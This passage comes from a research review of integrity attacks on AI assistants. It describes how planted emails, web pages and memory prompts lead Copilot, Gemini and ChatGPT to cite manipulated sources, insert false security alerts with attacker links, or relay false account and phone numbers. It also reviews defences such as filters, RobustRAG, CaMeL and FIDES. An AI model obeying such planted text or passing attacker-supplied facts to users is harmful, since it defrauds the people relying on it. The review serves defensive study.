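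Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains how Copilot can cite a genuine file for an answer the file does not support. Copilot numbers the sources it processes for a question. To cite one, the model writes a marker with the source's number, and the app turns the marker into a link. The researchers got Copilot to cite sources it would otherwise have left out, and chose where the citations appeared.

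They did this by typing requests to Copilot themselves, whereas the email in the Black Hat demonstration influenced the citation from outside. In both cases the link led to a real source, which makes it more convincing than an invented link because it works and the clerk may recognise the file. Copilot also displays the sensitivity label of a Microsoft file it cites, so a false account number could appear beside a label such as "Confidential".

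The links in Zenity's tests all came from Copilot's own list, which suggests that an invented source would be harder to produce there. Other assistants sometimes invent sources even without an attacker. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined 1,517 references from nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and had to adapt their scoring method because some references were made up or did not open.

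In the third variant, the attacker does not need to manipulate the citation. The assistant takes the number from a forged notice and accurately cites that notice as its source. A clerk who follows the usual advice to check the source will find the same number there and may become more confident in it. The clerk might still see that the notice came from an unfamiliar address, but not if the attacker sent it from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox.

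### False warnings in email and web summaries

Researchers have also made assistants add false security warnings to summaries of emails and web pages. The users had asked only for a summary, but the warning appeared in the same panel and style as the summary.

#### Gemini in Gmail

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient clicks the button to summarise it, Gemini adds a warning that their Gmail password has been compromised and gives the attacker's phone number to call. The warning seems to come from Google.

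The email needs no link or attachment, so a scanner that looks only for those would find nothing. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate partly because the recipient still has to call the number. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had published countermeasures, but Figueroa found the technique still worked in July 2025. Google says Gemini may leave malicious content out of a response or decline to answer.

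#### Copilot in Outlook and Teams

The security company Permiso tested a similar attack on Copilot in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026. It compared three places where a user can ask for an email summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook refused when the planted instructions were obvious, but was less predictable when the email was longer and more realistic. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it sometimes complied. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

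A user is unlikely to know about these differences. Someone who has seen Copilot block a suspicious email in Outlook might reasonably expect it to do the same in Teams.

In Permiso's main example, the summary ended with an alert about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link for securing the account. In some tests Copilot also put recent internal messages into the link, so clicking it would have sent them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the problem (CVE-2026-26133) within a week of Permiso's report and finished patching it on 11 March.

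Permiso calls the main danger "trust transfer", meaning that people who have learned to distrust emails do not apply the same caution to an assistant's summary of one. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti as saying that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant. This is plausible, but it is Ahmeti's own impression. Permiso, which sells security products, describes no test in which ordinary users saw the same alert in an email and in a summary.

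#### ChatGPT and web pages

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, moved the attack from email to the web. The researchers added hidden instructions to a software project's GitHub page, opened it in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a false notice, with a working link, that a new device had been connected to the user's account. Nothing in the reply indicated that the notice and link came from the web page. The attack also worked on a page the researchers hosted themselves, and they say the flaw was not in Firefox.

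In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the attacker's server. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the company's checks for suspicious web addresses may not apply.

OpenAI first told Permiso that it could not reproduce the problem. After a more detailed report, it classed the problem as not applicable and later as a duplicate of one that somebody had already reported. Permiso's timeline lists no fix.

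An attacker could use the same method to add a false account number to the summary of an invoice email, where it would look less out of place than a security alert.

### How often people open the sources

Most people seem to open few of the sources behind AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

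Pew may have missed some clicks, because it recorded only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches took place. The figure also covers every kind of search, and an accounts clerk about to make a large payment has much more reason to verify an answer than someone looking up the height of a mountain.

Ouyang and Narechania asked twelve undergraduates to put questions to nine assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate. Although this gave the students a reason to check, they hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every assistant. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with less accurate references.

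The group was small, and the questions were on general subjects, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The students may have known some of the answers already, or judged them by how plausible they seemed. A clerk can't check an account number from memory or by its plausibility, but may still not open the source.

People's own accounts of their habits are more reassuring. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 75% of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. This may be consistent with Pew's finding. A person who checks one answer in 50 can honestly say "sometimes", and many respondents said they checked by running a new search or visiting another website instead of following the assistant's links.

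Some survey respondents said they checked answers for work or for important subjects, which would include paying a supplier. But 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may miss errors that are hard to spot, and a valid account number at the wrong bank is such an error.

### How often people follow wrong answers

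*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports the experiment closest to an integrity attack. The researchers planted plausible false statements in an assistant's answers to imitate errors from several causes, including prompt injection. Participants had limited time to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and they could check the assistant's answers with a search engine. The researchers measured how far the false statements influenced each participant's finished work.

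The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises results from 77 participants. Those who relied too much on the assistant often copied whole paragraphs, started without properly understanding the task, and kept returning to the assistant. They sometimes hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. Participants who relied less on the assistant read the task carefully and looked for specific details.

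The habits may not have caused the mistakes, since a person in a hurry might both copy more and check less. Still, copying an account number from a reply into a payment form is normal and prevents typing errors, but it also lets the clerk enter the number without reading it closely.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that conversations with a language model moved people towards its answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. Participants estimated the odds of two possible answers before and after the conversation. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the model favoured the wrong one. When the model was wrong, participants who also saw arguments for both answers did better than those who did not.

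These participants could look for flaws in the model's reasoning, but the clerk usually gets only an account number, with no reasoning to examine. The result for people who saw both sides is more useful, because it supports showing the clerk both account numbers when the assistant's sources disagree.

### Whether warnings and visible sources help

Many assistants carry a notice that AI can make mistakes, which most people already know. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents generally disliked being reminded of this but liked advice to check the results, and some wanted more specific instructions on how to check. The survey did not test whether they would follow the advice.

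*The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of paragraphs of advice shown under different disclaimer conditions. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5, with wide variation, so some thought the disclaimers had affected them considerably. Ratings of paragraphs don't show whether participants would have checked a fact before acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

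The evidence for showing sources is more mixed. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested four layouts on 394 people: an expandable list, cards that appeared when users hovered over a citation, a list below the answer, and a sidebar. People hovered over sources much more when the layout made them prominent, but rarely clicked them in any layout.

The sidebar was also the only layout that increased how much participants changed their agreement with the claims they read. This may be because visible sources persuade people who don't open them. If so, a prominent link to a trusted file could help an attacker who has manipulated the citation.

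*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on an assistant's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. People relied less on an assistant that expressed uncertainty in the first person. But both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Sources help the clerk reject a false number only if they contradict it, and a forged notice does not. Expressions of uncertainty may not help either, because an assistant may express none when it retrieves a single clear notice that seems relevant.

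*Is That Clear?* also cites studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system encouraged them to think before accepting it, or when checking was more worthwhile. Users tended to like the first approach less. A company could accept some annoyance for the few answers that decide where a large payment goes, but would struggle to justify it for every question an employee asks.

None of these studies gave people altered payment details, and apparently no other experiment has done so yet. In a useful test, accounting staff would pay a set of realistic invoices using an assistant that gives one false account number, and researchers would count how many staff complete that payment without confirming the number elsewhere. A second group could receive the same number in an ordinary email. The difference between the groups would measure how much more convincing the number is when it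 comes from the assistant than from an email.

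## What has been seen outside demonstrations

In August 2025, Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. Little published data was available at the time to check this claim. Since then, researchers have searched more than a billion web pages for planted instructions, and security companies have described what they find in email. Fraudsters have also got false phone numbers into AI answers, apparently without prompt injection.

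### Hidden instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They then checked the matches, because many pages with such phrases are only articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches, on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched.

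They added injections found through two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted the injections by aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
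| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these injections come from website owners who object to AI systems reading their pages. The ones meant to improve a reputation are closest to integrity attacks, since their purpose is to change what a user hears about a product or a job applicant. One site had 1,262 injections instructing the assistant to send its user to a different website.

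Few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where text came from.

We can infer little about planted facts from these results, because a search for typical phrases can't find a page that simply gives a false phone number, and a model may be much more likely to repeat a false statement than to follow a crude instruction. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, one false passage among five succeeded about half the time.

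Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. Most of what it found was pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no counts, so the increase could amount to only a few pages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

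Google expects more and better attacks because assistants can now do more for an attacker who controls them and because criminals can automate their own work. This is a forecast, but its tone differs notably from that of the previous August's statement.

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, had described more serious attempts a month earlier. Four of its twelve examples tried to make an agent spend money, one of them by sending $5,000 to a PayPal account. Such attempts made up about 6% of the injections in Unit 42's data, compared with 29% that only tried to produce irrelevant output. The payment attempts were instructions to an agent, so they would not have given a false account number to a clerk who makes the payment personally.

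Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten more live examples, some aimed at financial fraud. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that shared templates on several sites suggested organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected. Such reuse could come from organised work or from people copying jokes from one another's websites.

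### Companies that plant a preference

The best-documented attempts to influence assistants' memory come from ordinary businesses. In February 2026 Microsoft reported over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to plant a preference in the assistant's memory when a user clicked a link. Most of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

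Microsoft's researchers found the prompts during a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Several came from health and finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made software package and a web page that generates the links. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

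Every company involved was a real business, and Microsoft found no scammers among them. These prompts are borderline integrity attacks, because whether a company deserves to be called a trusted source is partly a matter of opinion. None of them tried to plant a fact such as a supplier's account number.

The effect of the prompts is unknown. Microsoft counted distinct prompts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the preference, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

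Microsoft also points out that many of these companies' sites have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may give extra weight to a stranger's comment there, which the companies may not have intended.

### Emails written for the assistant

Evidence about email comes mainly from companies that sell email security, because researchers can't search other people's mailboxes the way they can search a public archive of the web. These companies rarely publish counts.

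On 7 October 2026 Barracuda described phishing emails that carried one message for the reader and another for the reader's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. The reader saw an attachment that would lead to malware or a stolen password. Hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so a reader who had overlooked it might go back and open it.

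Barracuda also described an invoice email that closely resembles the supplier case. It contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a vendor's payment details, to its summary. An employee who made the change would have sent the next payment to the attacker. Mascellino presents this as a real-world example but gives no date, target or outcome. Barracuda also did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

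Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported emails with hidden prompts for assistants in July 2025, about a week before Google called such attacks rare. Both claims can be true, since a company that scans a great deal of email will find some rare attacks. A Proofpoint executive quoted by IEEE Spectrum also says that recent attack emails contain instructions in text the recipient never sees, but gives no figures.

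In other cases the hidden text is meant for a security scanner. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, with hidden text that described the message to AI scanners as a routine, low-risk notice. The attachment exploited an old flaw in Windows. The attacker hoped the hidden text would get the email past the scanner and the invoice would deceive the employee.

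The closest thing to a count comes from an engineer at Sublime Security, another email-security company. He told IT Brew, for its article *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, that in a single week he had seen "a few dozen" different cases of phishing emails padded with harmless hidden text, including an entire romance novel, to mislead AI filters. He added, "We did not see it work." Criminals are clearly writing emails with AI systems in mind, but the published reports do not show an assistant passing a false fact from one of these emails to a real victim.

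### Fraudulent phone numbers in AI answers

The evidence is stronger for fake customer-service numbers. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted them in search results for years. The same numbers now appear in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. People who call them reach a fraudster who pretends to work for the company and asks for card details.

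ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), an alert the security company issued in July, showed Google's AI presenting such a number as genuine. ZeroFox got the same result with several other numbers and brands. It called the campaigns "not novel" but saw the use of AI answers to make the numbers more credible as an escalation.

The clearest evidence of deliberate planting comes from the security company Aurascape, which reported in December 2025 that an assistant had given a scam call centre's number as the official Emirates reservations line. The researchers got the same number when they asked about booking a British Airways flight. A model that invented numbers at random would be very unlikely to produce the same scam number for both airlines.

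Aurascape also traced the false numbers to documents that fraudsters had uploaded to hacked government and university websites, and to YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews that they had filled with airline names and their own numbers. They often wrote the text as questions and answers, which a model can easily quote. Aurascape says the fraudsters did not use prompt injection, so the false numbers worked the same way as a forged notice about a supplier's bank details.

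Some answers that Aurascape tested gave the correct number but drew on pages that contained a false one. False numbers can therefore be among an assistant's sources before they appear in its answers, so a test that checks only the answers will underestimate how much planted content the assistant retrieves.

A second company, CYJAX, found more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. This confirms that somebody was planting fake support numbers on a large scale, though the pages alone don't show how often an assistant repeated them.

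#### Planting and ordinary error

A wrong phone number in an AI answer is often just a mistake. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that models get more than a third of company phone numbers wrong. If this is even roughly right, a wrong number alone is poor evidence of an attack. An investigator would also want to know who answers the number and whether it appears on planted pages.

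Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode listed several contact numbers for Swiggy, an Indian delivery company that has no customer helpline. One was a real Swiggy line for businesses that want to join the service, which AI Mode listed by mistake. Two others appeared in no official directory, and fraudsters may have planted them. Tech Edition also mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre, but it is not clear that he got the number from an AI answer.

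Unit 42 found a site that imitated a well-known betting company and had a statement in its footer, addressed to AI systems, that it was the only official site. If an assistant had given a user this address, the user could have entered a password on a phishing page, but Unit 42 does not report that any assistant recommended the site. A model can also invent an address that nobody has registered, which a criminal may later register and use for fraud.

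#### Reported losses

At least one person seems to have lost money this way. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a Las Vegas property developer named Rivlin asked Google's AI in August 2025 for a phone number to arrange a shuttle to his Royal Caribbean cruise. The man who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices, so Rivlin gave him his credit card details. The next morning he found fraudulent charges on the card.

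The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, also says that victims reported losing money. A second entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), includes ChatGPT and classifies the false numbers as malicious manipulation. An AI system wrote both summaries from news coverage, so they add little independent evidence. The problem persisted in March 2026, when Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) discussed a new report in Wired.

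Google's statement of August 2025 was about prompt injection, and later scans of the web broadly support it. It does not cover these frauds, in which criminals used the simpler kind of integrity attack, which contains no instructions. People were already losing money to false facts in Google's own AI answers that month.

### Whether an altered account number has cost anyone money

None of these reports identifies a company that lost money because its assistant gave it an altered account number. The closest case, Barracuda's invoice email, has no named victim. Such a loss may not have happened yet. Fraudsters can already email a finance team directly, which earns them billions of dollars a year and doesn't require knowing which assistant the company uses or how it searches.

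Companies may also have suffered such losses and recorded them as ordinary invoice fraud. Suppose the clerk copies the attacker's account number from the assistant's reply and makes the payment. The bank's records show that an authorised employee paid a valid account. When the real supplier complains, an investigator searches the mailbox and finds a forged notice of new bank details. The notice seems to explain the loss fully, so the investigator has little reason to ask whether the clerk ever read it.

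The clerk may not mention the assistant either, especially if employees use it for everything. Asking it the question again may not reproduce the false answer, because its answer can change once someone has deleted the notice or corrected the supplier's record. Nothing connects the loss to the assistant unless the company has kept the original reply and the texts it was based on.

Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes Barracuda's simulation of a hijacked Copilot account, in which the emails looked similarly ordinary. Anyone who read them afterwards would have seen a familiar request to change bank details and no sign that the assistant was behind it.

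False phone numbers are easier to trace to an AI answer than false account numbers. Rivlin knew where he had got the number, and a journalist or researcher can put a similar question to the same public service. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private mailbox, so we would expect more published cases of false phone numbers even if both were equally common.

Sometimes even the fraudster would not know that an assistant was involved. If he sends a clerk a forged notice, and the clerk ignores it but later gets the account number from an assistant that has retrieved the notice, the fraudster will see only that the money has arrived.

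## Defences built into the assistant and how well they hold

A forged notice of new bank details passes through several stages before its account number reaches the clerk, and a developer can try to stop it at each one. The simplest measures are meant to detect bad text before the model uses it. Stronger measures restrict what the model can do or display afterwards, in case it has been fooled, but they also restrict what it can do for an honest user.

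### Filters on incoming text

A filter is usually a small model that reads each email, file or web page before the main model does and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. Developers can add one without changing the rest of the assistant. But a small filter can miss an instruction that the main model is capable enough to follow, according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*. A filter as powerful as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares filters to the firewalls that protect web applications, which it calls "at best a safety net".

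Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns developers to be wary of them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Careful wording also got an injection past bunq's filters.

Filters can also stop the assistant from completing legitimate tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark in which an assistant does simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks while reading data that contains an attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 78% of AgentDojo's banking tasks under attack without a defence, but only 34% with a detector. This is probably because a detector that blocks a suspicious bill also removes the details the assistant needs to pay it. Some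 tasks were impossible even without a detector, because the benchmark's injections had overwritten the information they required.

None of these defences helps against a forged notice that contains no instructions. Paraphrasing documents before the model reads them may not help either. *MIRAGE* (2025) found that planted content written as ordinary narrative withstood both paraphrasing and the addition of more documents.

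### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can mark which parts of the context are data and train the model to give its own instructions priority over anything in those parts. Marking alone takes little work, and it didn't reduce the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack. The model completed 82% of them when untrusted text was marked, slightly more than with no defence. Training takes more work, and a company that uses another company's model usually has to leave it to the supplier. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) argues that models trained in this way pick up superficial cues.

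OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI first trained another model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes a planted text, tries it in a simulator, and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions before its final attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one such attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI does not report how often attacks succeeded before or after the training.

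Even a well-trained model may give way to a persistent attacker. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. In coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded

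1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of the time. The measured rate is much lower, which suggests that some targets were far harder than others. An attacker who emails a clerk can't see the assistant's replies, so he doesn't get a hundred attempts with feedback. But he can practise on his own copy of the assistant, as Zenity's researchers did.

Narisetty and colleagues also cite a study of twelve published defences. In that study, attackers who knew how a defence worked and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

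A more basic problem is that this training teaches the model to treat an email as data rather than as a command, and the clerk's assistant is supposed to answer questions using that data. The model can therefore treat the forged notice exactly as its developers intended and still report the attacker's number.

### What the tests count as a successful attack

Most published tests would not record that false report as a successful attack. An attack on AgentDojo succeeds if the assistant calls the tool the attacker chose, according to *SecInfer* (2025). AgentDojo originally had 97 user tasks, 16 of them about banking, and 27 attacker goals, nine of them about banking. In a typical banking task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants the assistant to send as much money as possible to his account. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, scores direct harm and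 data theft.

Newer work often keeps this focus. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which traces how untrusted data influences an agent, defines the attacker's goal as an action the user did not authorise. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examines the model's output, but it deals with planted text that the model treats as a command, so a forged notice that the model treats as data falls outside its scope.

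At least one goal in AgentDojo affects only the reply. Text planted in a hotel review is meant to make the assistant recommend a particular hotel. *AgentSentry* (2026) examined this case with Qwen3-Max and found that all the assistant's tool calls fitted the user's request. A monitor that checked only those calls would have found nothing wrong. This is the closest case to the supplier attack, but it uses an instruction to plant an opinion, whereas the forged notice may simply state a false fact.

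*Render Before Reading* (2026) reported in September that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in its AgentDojo trials under the default prompt. But the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details, so the researchers also gave it a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. The default-prompt score can mislead, because hesitating before a payment doesn't protect the clerk, who asks a clear question that involves no payment.

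Narisetty and colleagues suggest that small models tend to resist injection when they only have to read and answer. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 19% of banking cases and 58% of cases involving the chat service Slack, but never in the office tasks. In one office task they examined, the model read an injected instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and summarised the user's appointments.

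The clerk is also asking the model to read and answer, but the attacker in that test had to make the model leave its task and send an email. An attacker with a forged notice only needs the model to finish its task using the wrong document.

The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested rarely followed injected instructions from real web pages, while Zhurekbay and colleagues often got GPT-5.5 to give false answers. The results aren't directly comparable, because Zhurekbay and colleagues designed their texts to succeed. Still, the fact that a model rarely follows injected instructions is poor evidence that it will reject a false account number.

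### Answering from each passage separately

Some retrieval systems limit the effect of a false fact, whether or not an instruction comes with it. RobustRAG, presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups. The model answers the question from each group alone, and the software combines the answers. In one version, the software collects keywords from all the answers and gives the most frequent ones to the model, which writes the final reply.

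Each passage belongs to only one group, so *k* planted passages can corrupt at most *k* answers. In a simplified version where the software reports the most common answer, the true account number *v* is certain to win if

*n*(*v*) > *n*(*w*) + *k*

for every other number *w*, where *n*(*v*) and *n*(*w*) are the numbers of unaffected groups that give *v* and *w*. If no genuine passage gives a different number, *v* only needs more than *k* groups. This guarantee holds however persuasive the planted passages are, because the model never reads them alongside the true ones.

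But it depends on the search finding enough true passages. In the earlier example with five passages, only the forged notice and the accounts entry contained an account number, so *n*(*v*) and *k* are both 1 and the vote is a tie. An attacker could win it by sending the notice twice. Three old invoices would protect the true number, but they would also outvote an honest notice if the supplier really changed banks.

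The method also takes more computation, since five groups need five answers from the model and a step to combine them. For bank details, it would be more useful for detecting conflicting answers than for choosing one by vote. If separate answers contain two different account numbers, the software can show both or refuse to choose. This check fails if the search finds only the forged notice, because the answers won't conflict.

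### Tracking where each value came from

Designers who use provenance tracking assume that planted text may fool a model, and limit what the model can do afterwards. In 2023 Willison proposed an early version, the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work without reading untrusted text and a second, quarantined model reads that text but can't use tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this pattern in two later systems, CaMeL and FIDES.

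Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published the CaMeL defence in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A separate, quarantined model handles untrusted content and returns values in a fixed format. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may access it. Before any tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy.

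Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Tallam and Miller put the completion rate at 67%, perhaps because they took it from results for a different model or version. They also estimate that a job involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds, and point out that a large company would have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools.

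#### How Microsoft's FIDES uses labels

Microsoft's FIDES, presented by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U.

A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two pieces of data combines their lists, so {Ann} ⊔ {Ben} = {Ann, Ben}.

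The software can't easily trace a model's answer to the passages that influenced it, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context. A single outside email would therefore make the whole answer untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted values in variables and gives the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have the quarantined model extract something from it. The planning model can also open the variable, but its own context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks actions such as bank transfers.

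Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives their results for the banking tasks. The completion rates come from runs without an attack.

| Assistant | Banking tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary assistant | 98.8% | 48 |
| Ordinary assistant with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 65.0% | 7 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 52.5% | 0 |

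The checks stopped every attack, but with them on, FIDES completed only about half the tasks. Many of these tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and once the assistant has read the file, the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment. Costa and colleagues regard most of the failures as the system working as intended. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the completion rate only to 56.2%. Both models are now old. A newer one might handle the variables better, but the policy would still block a payment based on an untrusted file.

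#### Attacks that change only the reply

These designs control an assistant's actions much more tightly than its answers. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper explicitly does not aim to prevent text-only harms, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. Tallam and Miller write that CaMeL "does not inspect what the agent ultimately outputs" and propose scanning replies for suspicious web addresses, hidden commands and contradictions with the task. A false but plausible account number would probably pass such a scan.

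Costa and colleagues also say that FIDES does not protect against attacks that change only the text. When they reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, they removed several types, including the hotel recommendation. In the travel tasks, this and other corrections reduced the count for one simpler version of their system from 12 to zero. No attacks succeeded against the full system with policy checks in those tasks by either count, but they do not claim that this result means the system prevents false reports.

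A developer could extend the protection to replies. FIDES treats a reply as harmless by default but still gives it a label. Costa and colleagues note that an app could show this label to the user or block untrusted text. They warn that allowing only trusted text in replies could make the assistant much less useful. For the clerk, an app could apply this restriction to bank details alone.

### The supplier question with provenance labels

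Suppose the clerk asks for the supplier's bank details and the search finds three documents.

| Document | Account number | Who could have written it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged notice in the clerk's inbox | *v′* (false) | Anyone with the clerk's address | U |
| Last year's invoice, received by email | *v* (true) | Anyone with the clerk's address | U |
| Entry in the accounts system | *v* (true) | Two employees who maintain supplier records | T |

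If an ordinary assistant reads all three, its reply has the label U ⊔ U ⊔ T = U, even if it gives the right number. The app would have to mark nearly every answer as untrusted, and the clerk would soon stop noticing the warning.

In a design like FIDES, the notice and the invoice go into variables, so the planning model reads only the accounts entry and reports *v*, labelled T. If the supplier has no accounts entry, the model can offer only a number from one of the emails, labelled U. A policy that requires trusted bank details would block that number, and the assistant would have to tell the clerk that the supplier isn't in the accounts system.

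Costa and colleagues found a similar problem when a user asked for a password reset link from their mailbox. The assistant failed to return the correct link because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. The researchers suggest returning only links from trusted addresses. This would be too weak for bank details, because a fraudster may be writing from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox. A company should instead decide whether to trust an account number based on who can change the record it comes from.

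The exact policy also matters if an agent makes the payment. Under the strict rule that Costa and colleagues define, both the decision to use a tool and every value passed to it must be trusted, but in their AgentDojo tests the rule for sending money checked only whether the decision was trusted. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay the supplier using the details in its latest email. The strict rule would block the payment because the account number comes from the forged notice. The rule used in the tests would allow it because the decision to pay came from the clerk, who is trusted.

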